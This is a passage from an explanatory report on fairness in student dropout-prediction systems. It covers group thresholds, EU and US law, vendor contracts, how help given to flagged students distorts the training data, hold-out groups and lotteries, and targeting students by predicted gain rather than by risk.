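Separate thresholds reduce precision least when places are scarce, and places were much scarcer in El Salvador than in Ontario. The Salvadoran programme had room for only about 13% of the roughly 75,000 students who dropped out each year, while the Ontario college had about 7,400 flags for about 11,100 students who did not complete. Separate thresholds might therefore reduce precision more in Ontario. The Salvadoran groups were also based on age relative to grade, which raises fewer legal problems than race.

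Narla tested a standard tool for setting group thresholds in eight evaluations, each comparing up to three models, in areas such as lending, criminal justice, health care and education. The tool narrowed the gap in flag rates in 9 of the 14 cases where the gap was above 20 points. It widened the gap in 3 of the 4 cases where the gap was below 5 points. Two of the evaluations used the same law school data. If only one of them is counted, the tool narrowed 6 of 11 or 7 of 12 large gaps, depending on which is kept.

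Of the five failures with large gaps, four disappeared when Narla excluded groups with fewer than 30 people in the test data. The fifth came from the education data, which covered 395 mathematics students grouped by sex. The thresholds for a random forest widened the gap from 24 points to 36 because the tool had set them on the same students used to train the model. The forest had almost memorized those students' results, so its scores for them were a poor guide to its scores for new students. With thresholds set on students the model had not seen, the gap fell below 1 point. A college should also set thresholds on students the model has not seen, but to do so it must know which students the vendor used for training.

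The tool did not keep the number of flags fixed, so some of its apparent successes meant little. In the lending data, one model predicted default for low-income borrowers almost three times as often as for high-income ones. The tool made the rates nearly equal by raising predicted default from under 4% to about 40% in every income group, twice the actual default rate. Part of the rise came from the tool's separate goal of balancing accuracy between defaulters and non-defaulters. A college can avoid this problem by fixing the number of support places first.

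Thresholds that work this year can fail after the vendor retrains the model. Narla proposes keeping a running total of how far the gap in flag rates between groups exceeds 11 points at each check, with an alert when the total passes 10. A gap that stayed at 15 points would add 4 points per check and trigger the alert at the third. Tutoring does not distort this monitor because it tracks flag rates. It has been tested only on simulated changes so far.

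### European law on group data

The European Union's AI Act places stricter duties on "high-risk" systems. In education, Annex III of the Act lists these as systems that decide admission or placement, evaluate learning outcomes, assess what level of education someone should receive, or detect cheating in tests. The list does not name dropout prediction. A system that assesses students' learning and steers what they study next probably qualifies, but it is less clear whether one that only ranks students for optional tutoring does.

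These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose vendors and users must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Whether the duties apply to a private college's older system could therefore depend on whether retraining counts as a significant change.

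According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (FPF, 2026), the regulation that amended the rule on sensitive data entered into force on 27 July 2026. It added Article 4a, which allows organisations to process sensitive personal data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Article 4a replaced Article 10(5), which covered only providers of high-risk systems. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) connects that earlier rule with providers' duty to examine their training data for bias. Article 4a also covers deployers, including colleges that use a vendor's system. It allows them to check for bias but does not require them to.

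The conditions are strict:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough;
- the college limits reuse, secures the data and controls who has access;
- no other party receives or sees the data;
- the college deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
- its records explain why it needed the data.

Because of the ban on sharing, a college auditing under this rule could not send students' ethnicity to its vendor and would have to run the check itself. The deletion rule suits a one-off audit better than permanent group thresholds, which require knowing each new student's group. Equality law, rather than Article 4a, determines whether a college may treat groups differently once it has found a gap.

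"Sensitive" here is a legal term that includes ethnic origin, religion and health but not age, sex or income. A European college could therefore repeat the Ontario comparisons by age and sex under ordinary data protection law.

The European Union also strengthened the duty of vendors to cooperate. If a college changes a high-risk system so much that the college becomes its legal provider, the original vendor must supply technical documentation, explain known limitations and give access for testing. This does not apply if the vendor had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system. It is uncertain whether new thresholds would be a large enough change, and few colleges would want to take on a provider's duties just to get this information and access.

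### American law on group thresholds

In the United States, thresholds that differ by race are legally dangerous. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination "on the ground of race, color, or national origin" in programmes that receive federal money, which includes public schools and most colleges. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Although that case was not about tutoring, a court would probably demand the same kind of compelling justification for a race-specific threshold, since it would use race to decide which of two students with the same score gets a scarce place.

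Measuring recall by race differs from setting thresholds by race, because an audit does not change how the college treats anyone. Thresholds based on family income, or on age relative to grade as in El Salvador, do not classify students by race, but a college that chose them as a stand-in for race could still face a legal challenge. Thresholds that differ by sex raise similar questions under Title IX, the law against sex discrimination in education.

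A college might also worry about disparate impact, where a neutral rule such as a single threshold harms one group more without adequate justification. Since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), private individuals cannot sue under Title VI's disparate-impact regulations, so enforcement depends on federal agencies. An executive order of April 2025 told agencies to give such cases low priority, and in December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations. The Education Department has separate regulations, and states have their own laws.

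The Federation of American Scientists' *Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails for Student Safety* (2026) warns that AI systems in schools may still conflict with Title VI, Title IX and disability law, particularly when biased historical data lead to disparate impacts. Narla also cites Title VI and Title IX but leaves open whether they cover a particular system. For now, a college probably takes on more federal legal risk by setting different thresholds for each race than by leaving a racial gap in recall, even where separate thresholds would reach more of the students who need help.

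### What a contract could require

Colleges have the most influence over a vendor before they sign. McConvey and colleagues recommend contracts that require the vendor to disclose who is in the training data and how it chose the features. They also want regular audits shared with student representatives, remedies when gaps exceed an agreed limit, and a right to retraining when the college's circumstances change. The failures described above suggest some more specific terms:

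- a numerical score for every student, not just a flag, with the version of the model that produced it;
- a list of the cohorts used to train each version, so that the college can set thresholds on other students;
- notice before retraining, and scores from the old and new versions for the same students;
- control over the number of flags and over any group rule, with no default definition of "disadvantaged";
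- miss rates and false-flag rates for each group, with the counts behind them;
- a field for the help each student was offered and received, which the college can export.

A single college may struggle to get these terms because a few companies dominate the market. Even a contractual right to an audit can be useless if the vendor does not cooperate or the college has nobody who can carry one out. The Federation of American Scientists therefore wants states to set common purchasing rules, require impact assessments for high-risk systems and provide technical assistance. A small district could then rely on the state's terms and expertise.

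Contract terms do not increase the number of advisers. At the Ontario college, about 5,200 of the 11,100 students who did not complete were never flagged. If the list stays the same length, new thresholds would mainly change which students are missed. Colleges that can afford more places may therefore help more students by adding them than by adjusting the scores again.

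## Repairing the training data and choosing whom to help

To predict who would fail without help, a school needs results from students who did not get help, or a way to estimate how the students who got it would have done without it. Several corrections can supply one or the other, but most require records that many schools lack. A school with sound risk scores must still decide whether to help the students at highest risk or those who would gain most, and these can be different students.

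### What to record

Dana's row in the training data held only features and a label, with no record of tutoring. The table shows a fuller row, with invented dates and figures.

| Item | Dana's entry | Why a developer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Features on the day of scoring | 15 January: 12% of days missed, one failed semester | Later figures may already reflect the help |
| Score and model version | 0.45, version 3 | Versions can score the same record differently |
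| Flag | Yes, threshold 0.40 | Thresholds change between years |
| Offer | 20 January: tutoring twice a week | Some students without help turned it down, and others never had the chance |
| Help received | 26 sessions, February to May | Students who came once and students who came every week had different help |
| Outcome | Graduated on time | This is the label |

The dates matter because help can change the features as well as the outcome. Suppose Dana's absences fall to 4% by the summer. If the district trains on the year-end figure, the data will show Dana as a student with few absences who graduated, and the model will learn nothing from that record about students who have missed 12% of days by January. Liley and colleagues treat features before and after an intervention as separate quantities in their model.

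If version 3 flags students with Dana's record and version 4 does not, the district can use the version number to compare how the two cohorts did, provided little else changed between them. The district also needs to record the same fields for unflagged students, because teachers help some of them too.

### Corrections that need no experiment

The simplest correction is to train only on students from before the system existed. The school already has this data because the first model was trained on it. The correction works only if a student with a given record is as likely to fail without help now as then, which becomes less believable every year. A state where some districts never opened the scores could instead train on recent students from those districts, but only if they resemble students elsewhere.

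A second approach adds a column for help to the data and scores every new student with that column set to "none". It needs similar students with and without help, and recorded features that account for why some got it. The second condition often fails. Suppose 100 students have identical records, but the more determined half have a 40% risk of failing and the rest have an 80% risk. Tutoring halves the risk, but only the determined half accept it. Tutored students then fail at a rate of 20% and untutored ones at 80%. The model estimates everyone's risk without help at 80%, when the average is 60%, and estimates that tutoring prevents three-quarters of failures instead of half.

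Recording offers separately can solve this problem. If the school offered tutoring to only some of the students with this record, and determination played no part in the choice, 50% of those with an offer would fail, compared with 60% of those without one, and 60% is the right risk score.

A third approach trains only on unhelped students and gives more weight to those who resemble the helped ones. Each unhelped student gets the weight 1 / (1 − π(x)), where π(x) is the chance that a student with record x gets help. Suppose 100 students have identical model inputs, but advisers also recorded which of them had jobs.

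| | With a job | Without a job |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 50 | 50 |
| Risk without help | 80% | 40% |
| Students tutored | 40 | 10 |
| Untutored students (failures) | 10 (8) | 40 (16) |
| Weight per untutored student | 5 | 1.25 |

Without weights, the failure rate among the 50 untutored students is 48%, or 24 failures. With weights, the 8 failures count as 40 and the 16 as 20, which gives the correct rate of 60%. These weights have a different purpose from the fairness weights described earlier, which equalise recorded failure rates even when the groups' needs differ.

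Reweighting cannot correct for unrecorded reasons for giving students help. Its estimates also become unstable when nearly all students of some kind get help. If advisers had tutored 49 of the 50 students with jobs, the remaining student would have a weight of 50, and that one result would move the group's estimated risk by 50 percentage points. Chen and colleagues point out that under a strict threshold every flagged student gets help, so there are no flagged students without help for the method to weight.

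A strict threshold does allow a fourth approach, comparing students just above and just below it. Suppose a school offers help to students whose predicted risk of failing is above 40%. If those just below the threshold fail at a rate of 40% and those just above it at 32%, the offer seems to prevent a fifth of failures. The school could then divide flagged students' recorded failure rates by 0.8 to estimate what they would have been without the offer, so a rate of 48% would become 60%.

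This assumes that nothing else changes at the threshold, that staff cannot move a score across it, and that the effect near the threshold is the same for students at higher risk. If tutoring prevents half of failures among students with an 80% risk, the school will record a failure rate of 40% for them and correct it only to 50% instead of 80%. Dividing every flagged student's rate by the same number also leaves their order unchanged, so it cannot repair a ranking that help has reversed. To repair it, the school would need a separate estimate for each group, and the Wisconsin study had too few students near the threshold to tell whether the label helped or harmed non-White students.

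### A random hold-out

Liley and colleagues name three ways to avoid the bias of naive retraining: fuller modelling, controlled interventions and a routinely maintained hold-out group. With a hold-out group, the school randomly selects some students to receive no help triggered by the model, though they still get the support teachers offer everyone. Random selection balances determination, jobs and other unrecorded factors, on average, between these students and the rest.

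In the earlier example, groups A and B had 100 students each, with failure rates of 60% and 40% without help. The school had 100 places, and help halved the risk of failure. Group A got all the places in the first year, and naive retraining then ranked B first. Suppose the school instead gives 20 of those places to randomly chosen students in B, leaving 20 randomly chosen students in A without help.

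| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Helped students (failures) | 80 (24) | 20 (4) |
| Unhelped students (failures) | 20 (12) | 80 (32) |
| Failure rate, all students | 36% | 36% |
| Failure rate, unhelped students | 60% | 40% |

A naive model would score both groups at 36%. A model fitted only to the unhelped students scores them at 60% and 40%, which restores the correct ranking. If the school repeats the hold-out every year, A keeps its priority. With the hold-out, 72 students fail, compared with 70 if A had every place and an average of 75 under naive retraining on the latest year's results.

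Those are expected numbers, and actual results will vary by chance. With 20 students held out in A, the two groups would appear in the wrong order about 5% of the time. Pooling two years of hold-outs reduces this to about 1%, while holding out only 5 students raises it to about 20%. A district with 12 Native American students cannot learn much from its own hold-out and would have to pool results with other districts.

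Well-meaning staff can also spoil the comparison. If counsellors saw the list and tutored 5 of the 20 held-out students anyway, about 53% of the held-out group would fail, and the next model would understate A's risk. The school must also wait for the outcome before it can use the hold-out data. If the outcome is graduation, a school that holds out ninth-graders this year will wait four years, so it may prefer to predict course failure.

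### Who bears the cost

Of the 20 students held out in group A, 12 fail without tutoring, and 6 would have failed with it. The students in B who took their places have 4 fewer failures than they would have had without tutoring. Later students gain from a better model, but those held out do not, and in this example all of them come from the needier group. This is a serious objection to a hold-out if the school knows that its tutoring works this well.

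Schools are seldom sure that an offer of help will benefit students, so the held-out students may lose nothing. The Dutch counselling trial found no benefit, and in the American dropout-prevention trial, one year's students were less likely to graduate if the programme had tried to recruit them. A school can reduce the possible loss by keeping students in crisis out of the held-out group and offering the held-out students places the following term. It can also tell families how it chooses. In the large Midwest trial, the comparison schools got the early warning system a year later.

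A lottery is easier to defend when there are already too few places. Suppose the invented college from the audit examples, with 100 students at 80% risk and 100 at 60%, now has 150 places. The 100 higher-risk students all get places, which leaves 50 for the other 100, so half of them will go without however the college chooses. Choosing whoever answers an email first would favour students with free afternoons. A lottery fills just as many places and gives each of the 100 an even chance. All 100 have an equal claim to a place, and the results of the 50 who miss out show the college how comparable students do without help, which it would not otherwise know.

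When risk scores have a margin of error of 0.03, as in Wisconsin, a student with a score of 0.61 has hardly any better claim to support than one with 0.59. A lottery among students whose scores fall within that margin respects individual fairness better than a sharp cut-off does.

The college learns nothing from the lottery about the 100 students at highest risk, since all of them get help. To learn about them, it could give each a 90% chance of a place, so that about 10 get no help. Each unhelped student then has a weight of exactly 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and the college doesn't need to estimate π(x). But the objection to a hold-out applies here too, because these students would otherwise have had places. A college that already trusts its estimates for the highest-risk students could reasonably limit the lottery to those near the cut-off.

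### Risk is not the same as gain

A student's gain from help is the treatment effect with the sign reversed, so that a larger number is better:

gain(x) = P(Y⁰ = 1 | X = x) − P(Y¹ = 1 | X = x).

The first term is the student's risk without help. A student can be at high risk and still gain little from help, for example when the tutoring covers algebra but the student is struggling because of a night job. A lottery provides data for both terms because the school can compare similar students who won and lost.

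Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, tested the difference on data from two trials at community colleges of the City University of New York. The trials covered more than 53,000 students who had not yet renewed their applications for federal financial aid. Students chosen at random got texts and emails urging them to file by a priority deadline at the end of June, while the others got their college's usual emails. The reminders raised the share who filed by the deadline from 37% to 43% in 2017 and from 38% to 50% in 2018.

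The researchers then asked whom a college should remind if it could reach only half the students. To estimate how much each student would gain from a reminder, they used a causal forest of 3,000 decision trees. Each tree splits past students into subsets whose responses to the reminders differ as much as possible. For a new student, the forest finds the past students who most often fall in the same subset as that student, then compares the filing rates of those who got reminders and those who didn't. The researchers tested each way of choosing students on people whose outcomes were not used to build the model. The table shows the results for 2017.

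| Who gets a reminder first | Share of the full benefit from reminding half |
|---|---|
| Students least likely to file | Less than a third |
| Students picked at random | Half |
| Largest gain, causal forest | 68% |
| Largest gain, simple model | About 75% |

Sending reminders to the students most at risk of not filing, as an early warning system would, worked less well than choosing students at random. Those at-risk students were unlikely to file with or without a reminder. Students who had dropped out of college by the spring also responded less to reminders.

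The simple model first predicts each student's chance of filing without a reminder, and then assumes that a reminder adds the same amount β to everyone's log-odds:

log[p / (1 − p)] = α(x) + βt,

where p is the chance of filing, α(x) depends on the student's record, and t is 1 with a reminder and 0 without. Take β = 0.3 as an illustration. A student with a 50% chance of filing goes up to 57%, but one with a 5% chance only to 6.6%, and one with a 95% chance to 96.2%. The model therefore favours students in the middle. It probably did well because a college can predict who will file much more accurately than it can estimate how much each student gains.

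Even with tens of thousands of students, the forest's estimates overstated how much students differed in gain. When the researchers checked the estimates against actual results, a predicted difference of 10 points corresponded to a real difference of roughly 6 to 8. Few districts have that many students or a trial that large, so a small district that ranked students by estimated gain might be ranking them mostly by noise.

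The order that worked best for reminders may be wrong for tutoring. A text message can prompt a student who is nearly ready to act, but it does little for one who cannot complete the form. In the tutoring study with IXL, however, the extra growth in test scores went mainly to the weaker students. Athey and colleagues suggest developing different messages for students who respond least. That seems a better use of their result than leaving those students out, especially since a college could afford to send reminders to everyone.

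### When ranking by gain leaves the worst-off behind

A group's average gain is its risk of failure without help multiplied by the share of its failures that help prevents. If that share is the same in every group, the groups at highest risk also gain most. If the risk is 60% in group A and 40% in group B, B gains more on average when the share of failures prevented in A is less than two-thirds of the share in B.

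Suppose tutoring halves the risk of failing for everyone who attends, but only 40% of students offered a place in A attend, because their bus leaves early, while all of those in B do. Offering tutoring then prevents 20% of failures in A and 50% in B, which lowers the average risk of failing by 12 percentage points in A and 20 in B. The table compares three ways to allocate the same 100 places.

| Places go to | Failures (A / B) | Total |
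|---|---|---|
| A, which has the higher risk | 48 / 40 | 88 |
| B, which has the larger gain | 60 / 20 | 80 |
| A, with tutoring moved into the school day | 30 / 40 | 70 |

Ranking by gain prevents eight more failures than ranking by risk, but A gets no help and the gap grows from 8 points to 40. The third row assumes that everyone in A attends once attendance no longer depends on the bus. A's gain then rises to 30 points, and both rankings put A first. The estimated gain reflects how the school now delivers the help, so a low estimate for a group may be a reason to change the delivery before giving the places to others.

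If the school cannot change how it delivers support, it can still give more weight to preventing a failure in A than in B. A comes first once a failure prevented there counts more than 20/12, or about 1.7, times as much. If the school states this weight, parents and staff can argue about it, which they cannot do if the school presents its ranking as a technical result.

Sometimes the disadvantaged group gains more from extra resources. He, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Inherent Trade-offs in the Fair Allocation of Treatments*, studied test scores and school funding in about 2,000 American counties. They classed funding as high or low and compared counties with larger and smaller shares of Black households. A causal tree, one tree of the kind that makes up a causal forest, estimated how much high funding would raise scores in different kinds of county. They then looked for the allocation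 with the highest average score, subject to three limits:

- the share of counties that could have high funding;
- the gap in average scores between the two groups;
- the gap between the groups in the share funded, among otherwise similar counties.

Setting the last limit to zero means treating similar counties alike, whatever their racial make-up. When there was little money to distribute, that rule kept the score gap from falling below a certain size. Letting the allocation favour counties with more Black households made smaller gaps possible and, where the limit on the score gap was tight, raised average scores considerably. Under one set of limits, counties in Louisiana, Mississippi, Alabama and the Carolinas became much more likely to get high funding. Favouring the disadvantaged group raised the overall average here because that group's scores seemed to respond more to money.

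*Causal Interventions for Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2018) found the opposite pattern in New York City. It supposes that the government could pay for a calculus teacher at 25 of 345 high schools and wanted as many students as possible to take a college entrance exam. The model allowed for students taking classes at nearby schools. The allocation with the largest total gain gave all 25 teachers to majority-white schools.

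They then limited what they call privilege, the part of a school's expected result that is due to its majority race. For each school, the model compares the expected share of students taking the exam with the share expected if the school's majority race were different, and the difference must stay below a limit τ. With τ at 0.046, the teachers went to majority-Black and majority-Hispanic schools, some of them in poor neighbourhoods in the north of the Bronx and Manhattan. At 0.084, more majority-white schools and fewer majority-Black ones got a teacher. A government could try a range of limits and see how much each one reduces the total gain.

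Neither study shows that its gains are real, because nobody assigned funding or calculus classes at random, and places with well-funded schools differ in many other ways. Both also concern whole counties or schools, whose students can have very different needs. Kusner and colleagues' limit also depends on knowing how a school would have done with a different racial majority, which no experiment can test directly. The two studies are most useful for showing that maximising total gain can favour either group, depending on which responds more. A school therefore cannot tell whether targeting by gain is fairer until it has estimated the gains for each group.

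### Why unfairness in benefit can only be bounded

Kallus and Zhou use the term "responders" for students who would pass only with help. If a school ranks students by gain, the natural way to check the result for fairness is to compare the share of responders in each group who got an offer. But even a trial cannot show how many responders there are, because the average gain it measures is the share of responders minus the share of students whom help harms.

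If help never harms anyone, the average gain equals the share of responders, and the measure becomes

(average gain among students with offers × share with offers) / (average gain in the whole group).

For example, a school might have two groups of 100 students and offer help to 50 in each. In group A, the average gain is 20 percentage points among students with offers and 10 among the rest. This means 10 responders have offers and 5 do not, so the school reaches 67% of responders. In group B, the gains are 15 and 10 points, so the school reaches 60%. The school seems to serve group A slightly better.

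Suppose help might harm up to 5% of students. Each harmed student cancels out one responder in the average, so either half of a group could contain up to 2.5 more responders than before. The share of responders reached could then be from 57% to 71% in A and from 50% to 67% in B. The difference could be as much as 21 points in A's favour or about 10 in B's. A larger trial would not narrow these ranges, because they come from uncertainty about how many students are harmed, not from the sample size.

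Kallus and Zhou think it is reasonable in many cases to assume that help does no harm, but this assumption can't be tested. An auditor should therefore report how much harm would overturn a conclusion. They also point out that a school could know every average gain exactly, rank students by it, and still reach a smaller share of responders in one group if that group's records are less predictive of who will respond.

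### What a simulated policy can establish

Many colleges have neither run a trial nor kept records of the help they gave, so simulation is an attractive substitute. In *An Auditable Policy-Simulation Framework for Student Dropout in Intervention-Free Data*, da Silva, Eicher and Longo (2026) built a tool for comparing support policies without retraining a model. They used 32,593 Open University enrolments to predict each student's chance of withdrawing in each week of a course. A student's predicted chance of still being enrolled is the product of (1 − weekly risk) over all the weeks so far.

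The simulated policy flags any student who has been inactive online for a week. For the next two weeks, the tool multiplies the student's risk of withdrawing by (1 − δ), where the user chooses δ. The table shows the predicted rise in the share of students still enrolled at week 18.

| Assumed cut in weekly risk | Rise in enrolment at week 18 |
|---|---|
| 8% | 1.1 percentage points |
| 20% | 2.7 percentage points |
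| 60% | 8.7 percentage points |

The results have to be positive because lowering a risk in the formula raises the product. da Silva and colleagues acknowledge this and do not present the figures as effects of real support. In a second version, the tool resets the student's record as if the student had logged in, and the model recalculates the risk, which gives a rise of 1.2 points. This seems less arbitrary, but it assumes that getting a student to log in removes the danger that the inactivity signalled. A student who opens the course page after a reminder may still be about to leave.

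The fairness results depend on the assumptions in the same way. The simulated policy changed the enrolment gaps by sex and disability by only about 0.05 percentage points, but the tool applied the same rule and the same effect to everyone. Judging by the table, if support cut weekly risk by 20% in one group and 8% in another, the gap between them would change by about 1.7 points, more than 30 times as much. A college needs to find out whether help works equally well for different groups, but the tool's user has to assume the answer before running the simulation.

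The data have no record of help, but some students may have had calls from tutors, so even the starting risks are not necessarily risks without help. The simulation can still help a college plan by showing how many students a rule would flag, in which weeks, and how effective support would have to be to reach a target. Average withdrawal risk was highest in the first four weeks, for example, so a college that waits for mid-term grades will miss many of those who leave. To find out whether its support works, the college could then use a lottery to decide which of the students flagged by its chosen rule receive it.

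### The European duty on feedback loops

The EU's AI Act has a rule on feedback loops in high-risk systems that "continue to learn" once they are on sale or in use. Under Article 15(4), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, developers must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the input for future operations, and must address any such loops with appropriate measures. As explained earlier, the high-risk duties do not apply yet and may not cover a tool that only ranks students for optional tutoring.

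The text does not specify whether a model that a vendor refits every summer "continues to learn". Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read the rule as applying to online learning, in which a model keeps updating itself as new data arrive, and not to offline models, which developers train once on a fixed dataset. Periodic retraining fits neither description. Each summer's model is fixed until the next one replaces it, which favours the view that the rule does not apply. But the product as a whole keeps learning from results that its own flags have influenced, which is the danger the rule describes, and the wording does not require learning to be continuous. A vendor whose software refits itself automatically would find it hard to argue that the rule does not apply, while one that builds a new model by hand every few years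 has a better case.

Vendors outside the rule would still have to meet Article 15(1), which requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Nolte and colleagues argue that feedback loops in offline systems may need attention under this provision because they can reduce accuracy. They add that the Act does not define consistent performance or specify how to measure it.

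Article 15(3) also requires vendors to state their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use. It does not specify whether accuracy means agreement with recorded outcomes or with the outcomes students would have had without help. A vendor could therefore publish a figure calculated from results that its own flags had changed, and a school that wanted the second figure would have to ask for it in the contract.
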